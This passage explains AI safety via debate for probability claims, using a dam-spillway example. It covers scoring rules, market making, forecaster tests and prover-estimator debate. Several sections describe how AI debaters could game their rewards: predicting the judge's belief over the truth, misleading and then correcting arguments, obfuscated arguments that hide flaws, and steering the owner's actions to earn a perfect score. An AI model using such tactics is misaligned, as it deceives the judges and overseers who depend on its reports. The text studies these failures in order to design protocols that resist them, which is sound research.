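The designer of a debate chooses the question the judge answers and the rule that turns verdicts or outcomes into rewards. The question determines how much the judge has to get right, and the rule determines what the debaters learn to say. Under one natural rule, Debater B gets a higher reward by abandoning the correct probability of 30%.

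### Four verdict questions

A designer could ask the spillway judge which debater is right, whose number is closer to the best estimate, whether the chance of failure is above 20%, or what probability the judge would give. The table shows how three judges might answer if A says 10%, B says 30% and 30% is correct.

| Judge's private estimate | Who is right? | Whose number is closer? | Is the chance above 20%? | What is your own probability? |
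|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Probably A | A | No | 12% (18 points too low) |
| 24% | Unclear | B | Yes | 24% (6 points too low) |
| 60% | Unclear | B | Yes | 60% (30 points too high) |

The question "Who is right?" has a clear answer only if one debater states the best estimate exactly. We assumed that B does, but real debaters will usually miss it by at least a little. If judges think both numbers are wrong, one might pick the debater whose number seems closer, and another might pick the debater who made fewer mistakes.

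Asking "Whose number is closer?" removes that ambiguity, because the judge only has to decide whether the best estimate is above or below the midpoint of 20%. But the midpoint moves when the debaters change their numbers. If A says 28% instead of 10%, the midpoint rises to 29%, and A wins if the judge's estimate is below that. If A stays at 10% and B expects the judge to settle on about 15%, B can expect to win by saying 16% and lose by saying 30%, the correct answer. Debaters who can choose their numbers will therefore learn to predict the judge's estimate instead of the gate.

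Asking the judge "Is the chance above 20%?" sets the threshold in advance. In the earlier repair example, a $2 million repair that prevents a $10 million loss is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 20%, so the owner can use the verdict to decide whether to buy it. Judges will find the question hardest when the best estimate is close to 20%, but mistakes there cost little. Wrongly refusing the repair costs the owner an expected $100,000 if the chance is 21%, compared with $1 million if it is 30%.

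This question still has to specify the event, the reference class and the evidence. A judge who treats probabilities as yes-or-no predictions, as some of Konold's students did, might also take it to mean "Will the gate fail?" and answer no. It would be safer to ask whether, given the evidence both debaters have today, more than 40 of 200 gates like this one would fail in a season.

Asking for the judge's own probability gives the experimenter the most information but demands the most from the judge. It is also hard to base the debaters' rewards on that probability. If A earns more when the judge's number is low and B earns more when it is high, both will exaggerate to a judge who averages their estimates. If each earns more when its own estimate is close to the judge's, both will again try to predict the judge. For a single decision with a known break-even point, the threshold question is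 the best of the four.

### Narrowing the answer by halving

A series of threshold questions can also produce a number. Each answer halves the range that remains:

| Question | Correct answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chance above 50%? | No | 0–50% |
| Above 25%? | Yes | 25–50% |
| Above 37.5%? | No | 25–37.5% |
| Above 31.25%? | No | 25–31.25% |
| Above 28.125%? | Yes | 28.125–31.25% |

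Five questions leave a range of about 3 percentage points. But if each answer is 90% reliable and the errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Later answers cannot correct an earlier mistake. If the judge wrongly says that the chance is 25% or less, the range ends up at 21.9–25% even when every other answer is correct. If the judge's one mistake is to say that the chance is above 50%, the range ends up at 50–53.1%, which is at least 20 points too high.

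The 59% figure makes the method look worse than it is, because judges will probably make most of their mistakes when the threshold is close to the best estimate. If the later answers are correct, the final range will be next to the threshold the judge got wrong, so a mistake about a nearby threshold still leaves the range close to the best estimate. For example, a mistake on the last question leaves a range of 25–28.1%.

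Taking the majority vote of three independent judges on each question would raise the reliability of each answer from 90% to 97%, and the chance that all five are correct to 87%. This requires fifteen verdicts and doesn't help if the judges share a misreading. One judge's errors may not be independent either, since a judge who takes 30% to mean a share of the season may also repeat the same kind of mistake at every threshold.

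The debaters can shorten the process by starting from the range they dispute. A and B agree that the chance is between 10% and 30%, so three questions can narrow the range to 2.5 percentage points, and the judge would answer all three correctly 73% of the time. But if both debaters are wrong in the same direction, the starting range leaves out the correct answer.

### When the debater closer to the outcome wins

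A designer could avoid relying on the judge by waiting until the season ends. One rule would count a failure as 100% and a season without one as 0%, and the debater whose number is closer would win. Under this rule, the lower number wins whenever the gate holds. If the true chance of failure is 30%, A's wrong answer of 10% wins 70% of the time.

B can reverse this by saying 9%, which beats A's 10% in the same seven seasons out of ten. A can reply with 8%, and they can keep going lower until both say 0%. Neither gains by leaving 0%, because the debater with the higher number wins only when the gate fails. Both debaters move towards 0% whenever the true chance is below 50% and towards 100% whenever it is above 50%, so their numbers show only which outcome is more likely.

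Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe the same problem in contests that give one prize to the forecaster with the best score. In their example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both are honest, the first expects to win only 20% of the time. By reporting more than 90%, the first expects to win 80% of the time.

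Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely submissions, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

A better rule for picking the winner would not fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes completely determine the winner, honesty cannot always be strictly the best policy. A forecaster can state any of infinitely many probabilities, but with a fixed number of forecasters such a rule has only a few possible results, so some different reports must lead to the same result.

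### Rewarding the difference in Brier scores

Being honest becomes a debater's best strategy if the reward depends on how much better one debater scores than the other. If the true chance of failure is 30%, A's expected Brier score is 0.25 and B's is 0.21 (lower is better), as in the earlier comparison.

Suppose B's reward is A's score minus B's, and A's reward is the reverse. A still comes out ahead in seven seasons out of ten, but by only 0.08. In the other three, when the gate fails, B comes out ahead by 0.32. On average, B gains 0.04 per season.

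Neither debater can expect to gain by misreporting. Let *p* be the true chance, *a* be A's number and *b* be B's. The expected Brier score for saying *b* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*b* − *p*)². The first term is the same for both debaters and cancels, so B's expected reward is (*a* − *p*)² − (*b* − *p*)². B controls only (*b* − *p*)², which is smallest when *b* = *p*. The same applies to A.

A debater who doesn't know the true chance should state the probability it believes. If A believes 10% and B believes 30%, each expects to gain 0.04 by saying so. Because the grade is calculated arithmetically, no reviewer's outcome bias can affect it.

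However, under this rule the debaters must be free to choose their numbers, because a debater that has to defend 10% cannot improve its score by being honest. If both conclude that 30% is right, both earn nothing and have nothing to argue about. The rule also rewards only the number, so a debater could say 30% and support it with a misleading argument without penalty. The rule can train debaters to make honest forecasts, but they need a separate reward for explanations that help the judge.

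If the designer can give only one prize, a lottery can preserve the incentive. Witkowski and colleagues start each of two forecasters with a 50% chance of winning, then adjust it by half the difference in their scores. In the spillway dispute, A would have a 54% chance of winning if the gate held, and B a 66% chance if it failed. B's overall chance would be only 52%. They prove that, under mild conditions, no other rule that rewards honest forecasts from two forecasters on one event can do better without favouring the less accurate forecaster in some other case.

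### When the owner acts on the forecast

A forecast can change the outcome it describes, which gives a forecaster another way to improve its score. Suppose a dam's owner relies on a single AI forecaster and rewards it for accuracy. The gate has a 15% chance of failing, so the $2 million repair is not worth buying. If the forecaster reports 15%, its expected Brier score is 0.13. If it reports 25% instead, the owner buys the repair, which prevents any failure. The forecaster can then predict a 0% chance of failure for the repaired gate and get a perfect score of 0.

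In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes removing this incentive by rewarding two or more forecasters according to the difference in their scores. If the repair makes the gate easy to predict, both forecasters can predict it, so neither gains an advantage. Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the true probabilities and the decision-maker combines their forecasts with a suitable rule, the decision-maker chooses their own preferred option in every equilibrium. With two forecasters, a decision-maker with ordinary preferences over risks can average the forecasts. Averaging encourages debaters to exaggerate when they are rewarded for moving the judge's estimate, but not when they are rewarded for accuracy.

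In Hudson's experiments in a simple simulated environment, training on the difference in scores also improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. But the assumption that everyone knows the true probabilities is strong. And forecasts about the option the owner rejects can't be checked against an outcome, so the incentive to be honest about that option is weak.

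Repairs also reduce the evidence available for scoring. If the owner repairs every gate the judge thinks is risky, most gates left to score will be ones that looked safe. The owner may never get to test the forecasts on which the debaters disagreed most.

### How many resolved cases it takes

B's expected gain of 0.04 per gate is small compared with the luck involved, which is why the experiment proposed earlier would need about 84 gates. In general, if one debater states the true chance *p* and the other is wrong by *g*, the better debater's average lead is *g*² per case, with a standard deviation of 2*g*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The number of independent resolved cases needed for the expected lead to equal two standard errors is therefore

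*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *g*²

For the spillway numbers, this is 16 × 0.21 ÷ 0.04 = 84. The number rises quickly if the debaters are closer together or the event is rare:

| Correct number | Wrong number | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 84 |
| 30% | 20% | 336 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,344 |
| 3% | 1% | 1,164 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | about 12,000 |

Even 84 cases are too few for a dependable test, because the observed lead will vary around the expected one and exceed two standard errors only about half the time. An 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors requires about 170 cases. The lottery needs far more, because it reduces each difference in scores to a win or a loss. If the prize went to whoever won the most lotteries, B's expected lead would take about 2,500 gates to reach two standard errors.

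A short forecasting record can mislead. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) list forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary fan who gave the Washington Nationals a 60–80% chance in every game. The fan's average Brier score (lower is better) works out at 0.27, which beats the betting odds (0.295) and the website FiveThirtyEight (0.30) but is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

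Choe and Ramdas then compared the betting odds with FiveThirtyEight over 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019. The odds were better on average, but the evidence became clear only after about 10,000 games. Their method lets an observer check the results after every game and stop at any time. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checking raises the chance of mistaking luck for skill.

The cases also have to be independent. If one flood tests 84 gates on the same river, the gates may all fail or all hold, and the season provides much less evidence than 84 independent cases would. Witkowski and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where every event has the same outcome as the first, further events don't help identify the better forecaster.

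Both debaters must forecast the same gates, because the Brier score depends on how predictable the events are as well as on the forecaster's skill. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by a Metaculus staff member, illustrates this with an oracle whose average Brier score is 0.085. The post explains that a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get that score from questions on which the likelier answer had about a 90.6% chance. An equally skilful forecaster could score worse on harder questions.

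The post also suggests comparing forecasters' actual scores with the scores they should expect if their own probabilities are right. A forecaster who says 10% should expect 0.09, so A's average of 0.25 would suggest that A is overconfident. But this comparison can't be used as a reward, because a forecaster who always says 50% expects and gets exactly 0.25.

A dam authority with hundreds of gates could collect enough cases in a few seasons. For an event decades away, a designer would need a substitute such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's estimate.

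### The forecaster's dilemma

If the designer scores only the cases that end in failure, a debater scores best by reporting a 100% chance of failure, whatever its actual estimate, even under a proper scoring rule. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

A less extreme bias also distorts the probabilities that debaters report. Suppose the authority reviews every failure but only a tenth of the gates that hold. A debater that believes the chance of failure is *p* gets the best expected score by saying *p* ÷ (*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). If it believes 30%, it should say 81%. If the authority cannot choose in advance which gates to review, it can restore the incentive to be honest by giving ten times the weight to each reviewed gate that held.

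Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation of 10,000 observations. One forecaster makes the best possible predictions, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each one. Across all observations, the extremist's mean squared error is about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). But on the largest 5% of observations, the extremist's error is smaller (1.61 against 2.12). Reviews after a disaster can have serious consequences. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. A higher court later acquitted the scientists.

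The same mistake can occur when a reviewer includes every case but sorts them by outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of groceries that nobody bought on a given day. The forecasts for these items were all above zero, so they all look too high, even if the forecaster was perfectly calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and then checking the outcomes.

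In the spillway records, 30% of the gates that the careful forecaster gave a 30% chance of failing did fail, as did 5% of those given a 5% chance. Of the 100 gates that failed, the forecaster had given 60 a 30% chance and 40 a 5% chance, an average of 20%. A reviewer who looked only at the failed gates might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated the danger.

### Market making

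Scoring rules need outcomes, so they cannot directly reward a debate about an event that nobody will observe in time. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a variant of debate that uses the judge's own probability instead. One model predicts what the judge will believe at the end. A second model, the adversary, looks for an argument that will move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. The first model is given the argument and predicts again, and the two models repeat this until the predictions stop changing.

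The judge then reads all the arguments and states a probability. Training rewards the first model for predicting that probability and the adversary for how far each argument changed the prediction. After training, the designer keeps the first model and discards the adversary. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes the idea as a market in which traders buy and sell claims at prices set by a market maker until the price settles.

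Suppose the first model predicts that the spillway judge will settle on 10%. The adversary points out the old hoist, and the prediction rises to 30%. The adversary then finds an inspection report that lowers it to 20%. Next, the adversary shows that the report describes another gate, and the prediction goes back up to 30%. If no further argument would move the judge, the model has learned to answer 30% at once.

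The adversary in this example moved the prediction by a total of 40 points, although a single honest argument would have moved it by only 20. A model that plans ahead could therefore get more reward by first misleading the judge and then correcting the mistake. Hubinger proposes training the adversary to be myopic, so that it considers only the reward for its current argument. It is uncertain whether a designer could reliably ensure this.

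Market making suits probabilities because the answer can be any number and nobody has to win. But the first model is trained to predict the judge's final belief rather than the truth. If the judge persistently misreads a 30% chance as 30% of the season, the model will learn to predict that misreading. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince people more than true ones, but hopes that letting the adversary question its earlier versions would expose its lies.

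An honest judge may also give poor feedback. Early in training, when both models argue badly, a judge who reports an honest probability will often leave it unchanged. Suppose the adversary correctly says that old hoists fail more often but quotes no records. A sensible judge may stay at 10%, so the adversary gets no reward for moving towards a good argument. The same problem affects ordinary debate, where the judge may learn little about the gate from one debater's mistake, so an honest judge will barely reward the debater who noticed it.

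The problem can return late in training if the models have become reliable. The judge then has good reason to believe them without checking, which gives them little reason to justify their claims. A judge could instead accept every claim that the opponent leaves unanswered, but that rewards whoever speaks last. One compromise is to accept an unchallenged claim only if its speaker could probably have defended it in a further, shorter debate. Designers could also first train the models on human debates, so that their early arguments are good enough to affect an honest judge.

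A critic who replied to Hubinger also objected that in market making, the judge has to reach the right answer from the arguments shown. If the judge can add only two numbers at a time, a debate about the total of a long list can still narrow to a single addition, as in the dispute about primes, but market making would have to show every step.

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the first model's answers to smaller questions. The critic pointed out that the judge would then have to trust answers that nobody had checked, and that two wrong answers could support each other. The critic also doubted that the predictions would always settle, since for every answer there might be some argument that would move the judge away from it.

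### Testing two forecasters against each other

Where outcomes are available, comparing two forecasters is easier than testing one alone. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) summarises Alvaro Sandroni's proof that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that a true expert is certain to pass, by choosing forecasts at random in a carefully designed way. A good calibration record therefore cannot prove that a forecaster knows anything about the gates.

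Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. The tester does not need to know those probabilities, and can choose in advance how reliable the test is and how many cases it uses. The one exception, which Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) explain in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, is that the test may fail to separate the two if the uninformed forecaster's predictions are close to the informed one's. In that case, it matters less whom the owner believes.

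The test compares the probabilities each forecaster gave to the observed outcomes. If A gives each gate a 10% chance of failing and B gives it 30%, each failure multiplies the odds in B's favour by 3, and each gate that holds multiplies the odds in A's favour by 9/7. If 9 of 30 gates fail, the combined ratio favours B by about 100 to 1. Luck can still mislead the tester, because even if B's 30% is correct, there is about an 8% chance that five or fewer of the 30 gates fail, which would leave A ahead.

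Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test uses the same ratio to rank two forecasters when neither is right. Suppose a fair coin decides each day whether it rains. If one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%, the test will eventually rank the first higher. It identifies only the better of the two, so a forecaster can rank first without being good.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. This resolves an earlier puzzle about the spillway records, in which a forecaster who said 10% for every gate and one who distinguished the hoists were both calibrated:

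| Lazy forecaster | Careful forecaster | Gates | Proportion that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 200 | 30% |
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 5% |

The lazy forecaster's 10% is correct over all the gates, but it is 20 points too low among the gates to which the careful forecaster gave 30%, and 5 points too high among the rest. The careful forecaster is right in both groups. Feinberg and Stewart prove that someone who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the other forecasters do, while false experts will fail it in all but a small set of possible worlds.

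### Reconciling two sets of forecasts

Roth and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a procedure for resolving disagreements. Two parties share the same data, and each has a model that gives a probability for every case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the cases on which the models differ by more than some chosen amount, such as 10 percentage points.
2. Divide them into those where the first model gives the higher probability and those where the second does.
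3. In one of these groups, compare each model's average forecast with the proportion of cases in which the event happened. If the models disagree on enough cases, at least one of the groups will show that one model is substantially wrong.
4. Shift that model's forecasts for the group by the size of its error, then start again.

In the spillway records, the procedure first finds the 200 old-hoist gates, where the lazy forecaster says 10% and the careful one says 30%. Since 60 of them failed, the lazy forecaster has to raise its forecast there to 30%. This lowers its Brier score on all 1,000 gates from 0.09 to 0.082. If the parties then decide that a difference of 5 points also matters, the lazy forecaster has to lower its forecast for the other 800 gates from 10% to 5%, based on their records. This lowers its score to 0.08 and makes the two sets of forecasts the same.

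Every correction reduces a model's error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends with two models that agree on almost all cases. Roth and colleagues also show that the amount of data the process needs does not depend on how complicated the models are.

This would make a human judge's job much easier. The debaters don't have to argue about which reference class is natural, because their disagreement defines a group of gates, and the judge only has to check how many of those gates failed. To use the procedure, the judge must ask both debaters for forecasts of many gates, since two forecasts for one gate don't define a group.

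Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. They imagine a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, the true probability for each day is 0% or 100%, but no record of the weather could distinguish the two worlds. Similarly, if both spillway models leave out the hoist and give every gate 10%, they agree from the start and there is nothing for the procedure to correct. A third model that includes the hoist could disagree with them, which would give the procedure something to correct.

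The disputed gate might also be one of the few on which the models still differ at the end. Roth and colleagues illustrate this problem with an imaginary person called Kasey, whose forecast remains in dispute although the models agree about 99% of people. They cannot say what Kasey's true probability is, but since there are few such people, a decision-maker can have experts examine each case or give each person the benefit of the doubt. For a gate, that could mean sending an engineer to inspect the hoist, or using the higher estimate when deciding whether to repair it.

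## Protocols that split a claim into parts and check the numbers for consistency

Reconciling two sets of forecasts gives the judge an easy count but requires many gates. A designer who has only one claim can instead split it into parts, let the debaters argue about which part is weak, and ask a person about only that part. The dispute about primes worked this way. Researchers have since extended the idea to cases where people's answers vary and the debaters are unsure about the parts.

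### When people's answers vary

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The oracle is stochastic, meaning that each answer is an independent random draw, so the same question can get different answers. The debaters carry out a plan that consults the oracle at some steps and ends in yes or no.

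One example is a plan to review the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step of the plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. When a debater excludes a study, it also states how likely a person would be to call that study flawed, say 75%. Its opponent can accept this or stop the debate. If the opponent stops the debate, human raters say whether that one study is flawed, and the debater wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

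The raters never have to read or state a probability, so they cannot confuse a 30% chance with 30% of the season. But the 75% is the share of raters who would call the study flawed, not the probability that it is flawed. If three-quarters of raters would call a sound study flawed, a debater who says 75% still wins.

The protocol also makes it harder for a debater simulating a flood season to choose convenient weather, the problem that Irving and colleagues left open. The debater states only the probability of heavy rain on a given day. To decide whether it rains, each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the two are added and the whole number dropped, so neither debater can control the result alone. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 add up to 1.33, which leaves 0.33, and it rains if 0.33 is no higher than the stated probability.

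Small errors can still add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan approves a dam only if inspectors pass all 100 of its parts. The dam is certain to pass if every part is, but it has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) if each part has a 99% chance. The protocol therefore requires the plan to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that shifting the probability of each human answer by at most some amount shifts the probability of a final yes by less than *K* times that amount. For the dam, a shift of 1 percentage point moved the result by 63 points, so *K* must be more than 63. If the dam needed only a majority of its parts to pass, *K* could be 2.

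Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this figure. The number of human answers needed depends on *K*², not on the length of the plan, but even when *K* is 1, the published protocol requires the debater's stated probability to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the observed share, which takes roughly 20 million answers for a single step. A practical version would need a looser tolerance. For example, about 300 independent raters could estimate a share near 75% to within 5 percentage points.

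The debater must also write out every step in a form that a person could check. This is demanding for an AI system that has just written a large program or simulated a river. Giving only the steps that the opponent asks about would be less work, but it would let a dishonest debater hide a flaw.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can make an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which one, and the debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. The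 opponent has a one in a million chance of guessing correctly in six rounds out of six.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described this obfuscated arguments problem after it appeared in experiments with human debaters. It could easily arise in the spillway dispute. Debater A could defend 10% with a long computer simulation and claim that every module is correct. Debater B might know from the maintenance records that the result is wrong but be unable to find the faulty module. If the rules require B to point to the error, A wins.

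### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the defence is to be true. In the version of July 2026, a debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no.
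2. The estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A computer draws a yes or a no with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into parts. A fixed rule determines how the answers to the parts combine.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the parts. The computer draws one combination and applies the rule.
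5. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. The prover chooses one part, and the debate repeats from step 3 with the estimator's probability for that part.
7. When a part is small enough, the human answers it, and this answer replaces the computer's draw.

The human therefore answers only one small question, in the last round. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the facts the human needs, so the prover cannot tailor them to the dispute.

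The rounds count down to 0, and in round *k* the prover's reward is

*r*ᵏ × *s* × (*m* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability, and *m* is the result, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover claims that *p* is too low (*s* = +1), too high (*s* = −1) or about right (*s* = 0). The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The designer sets *r* below 1, so the stakes grow as the debate goes on and the human's answer counts most.

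### One debate in numbers

Suppose the question is whether more than 40 of the 200 old-hoist gates on record failed. The answer is yes, since 60 did. The gates are in five regions, each with 40 gates and 12 failures. The prover splits the claim into five parts, each stating that at least 12 gates failed in one region. Any four of these parts are enough to prove the claim, because together they guarantee at least 48 failures.

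We set *r* at 0.4 and let the human check a region after one split. The prover's opening reward is then 0.4² = 0.16 if its answer matches the computer's draw. The table shows the honest prover's average reward if the estimator is honest, if it doubts the main claim but then accepts the parts, and if it doubts both.

| Estimator's probability for the claim | For each region | Opening reward | Reward after the split | Reward after the human's answer | Total |
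|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the estimator gave the claim a probability of 50%, but its probabilities for the regions imply that the claim is certain, so the prover receives 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.20.

In the third row, the estimator avoids the contradiction by giving a 50% chance that all five parts are true and a 50% chance that exactly two are false, with every pair equally likely. The claim then still has a 50% chance of being true, and each region's part has an 80% chance. But the human reads one region's records, which cover 40 of the 200 gates, and finds the 12 failures, so the prover earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. The estimator's goal is to minimize the prover's earnings, so it does best by telling the truth.

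### Probabilities that the prover cannot fault

The estimator can also defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. In the large-number example, it runs the quick test and gives a 0% chance that the number is prime. Exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but the estimator can't identify which, so it gives each claim that a range has no factor a 90% chance of being true.

The prover doesn't know either. If it picks a range and says that 90% is too low, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, but it loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. It does no better by saying that 90% is too high.

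The theory calls such probabilities outcome indistinguishable from the truth. This means that a prover who sees the estimator's probabilities and a set of answers cannot, with any test it can run, distinguish real answers from random draws made with those probabilities. Such a prover cannot earn much by betting that the probabilities are wrong.

This is stricter than ordinary calibration. The lazy forecaster's 10% for every gate was calibrated, but a prover that can recognise old hoists could fault it. The estimator therefore has to account for the hoist's age, but it can ignore a crack that the prover cannot detect. Probabilities that withstand this prover may still be far from the truth.

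### Stable arguments

An estimator that can defeat a false argument by spreading doubt over its parts might defeat a true one the same way. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover's argument to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. The designer sets *r* to 1/ρ.

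Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug show it to be effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies do. Someone would have to overturn 10 of the 40 to remove the majority. If the 10 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear. The combined chance of error is four times the chance for each study, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 600 studies in the same proportions.

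In the regional argument, ρ is 2.5, which is why *r* was 0.4. An argument that fails if any part is wrong is much less stable. Suppose the prover offers a calculation with ten steps, all of which must be right, and the designer keeps *r* at 0.4. The estimator can give the result a 50% chance and say there is a 50% chance that exactly one step is wrong. Each step then has a 95% chance of being right, so the estimator loses only 0.05 when the human answers. The honest prover earns 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, less than the 0.16 it would earn against an honest estimator, so the estimator benefits from false doubt. The designer could fix this by lowering *r* to 0.1, but the prover's reward for a correct answer would then be only 0.01.

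An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one part is true given the answers to others. This caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the original three authors, found the error and corrected it by using marginal probabilities, each part's overall chance of being true. The change matters because wrong answers can occur together, and the corrected definition allows for every pattern in which they do. In the third row of the table, for example, the estimator doubted the regions in pairs, so a 20% doubt about each region produced a 50% doubt about the whole claim.

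### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average reward. If the prover can correctly answer every part that might come up, and its splits are ρ-stable, its average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. This holds however much computing power the estimator has. In the regional example, the guaranteed average is 1/2.5² = 0.16. If each condition holds for 99% of questions, the guarantee covers at least 98% of them.

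Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. In the regional example, a prover that is right on 70% of questions would earn about 0.11 instead of 0.16. The soundness half of the theorem does not require stable arguments, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims.

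The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so an individual debate can still reward a false answer. The estimator can also require a lot of computation. The limit on its computation contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and more than a billion for ten. The training signal also weakens in deep debates. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds of splitting, a useful signal could require on the order of a million debates.

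The soundness proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find an estimator some other way.

Beth Barnes, who had helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an earlier summary of the protocol. Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. A designer could already avoid rewarding hidden flaws by rejecting every suspicious argument, but it is harder to accept the honest arguments that look the same. In the spillway dispute, a correct simulation that depended on many delicate steps could lose along with a faulty one.

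### The first training experiment

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator. They took the questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages, and used a larger AI model in place of the human in the last round. They rewarded the estimator by its Brier score and the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

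Neither model clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate, the parts the prover gave had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not clearly do better than the 1-billion-parameter model.

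Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice, and that scale alone did not cause the failure. The experiment is weak evidence for this because even the largest model was small by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, the judge's answers were noisy, and no test included a deliberately hidden flaw. The results do show that a prover has to learn to split claims sensibly before the rewards can work as intended.

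Researchers could test the protocol without training any AI models. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for experiments in which people play the prover and estimator. It also proposes testing how much small changes affect the results of such protocols, since it may be impossible to prove that real arguments are stable.

### Yes-or-no questions and real probabilities

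The estimator's probabilities differ in meaning from the 10% and 30% in the spillway dispute. The theorem covers questions with a definite yes-or-no answer, where a person with enough time could check a proof of whichever answer is correct. One example is whether more than 40 gates on record failed. The records already contain the answer, so an estimate of 50% reflects only the estimator's uncertainty about it. But nobody can prove whether the disputed gate will fail this season until the season ends, so the human in the last round would have nothing to check.

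Debate with a stochastic oracle includes chance but still ends in yes or no. It separates plans that end in yes at least two-thirds of the time from plans that do so at most one-third of the time. A plan that simulates one flood season and ends in yes when the gate fails will end in yes 30% of the time if B is right and 10% if A is right. Both rates are below one-third, so the protocol cannot distinguish between them.

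A designer could fix this by having the plan simulate 50 seasons and output yes if the gate fails in more than 10 of them. The plan would then return yes 92% of the time if B is right and only 1% of the time if A is right. The debaters would have to defend the probabilities inside the simulation, such as the chance of heavy rain after a wet day. Weather records cover many wet days, so they can be used to check that figure, but they cannot show how often this particular chain would snap. Simulating more seasons would also give small errors more chances to add up, so *K* might rise, and the judge would then need more answers.

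The simplest change to prover-estimator debate is to replace the gate's probability with a count from a stated reference class, as in the regional example. This avoids the problem of chance, but someone still has to choose the class. The designer could instead ask whether an agreed procedure for weighing the evidence gives a result above 20%. That is also a yes-or-no question, but A and B disagree about the procedure because they disagree about which gates to count.

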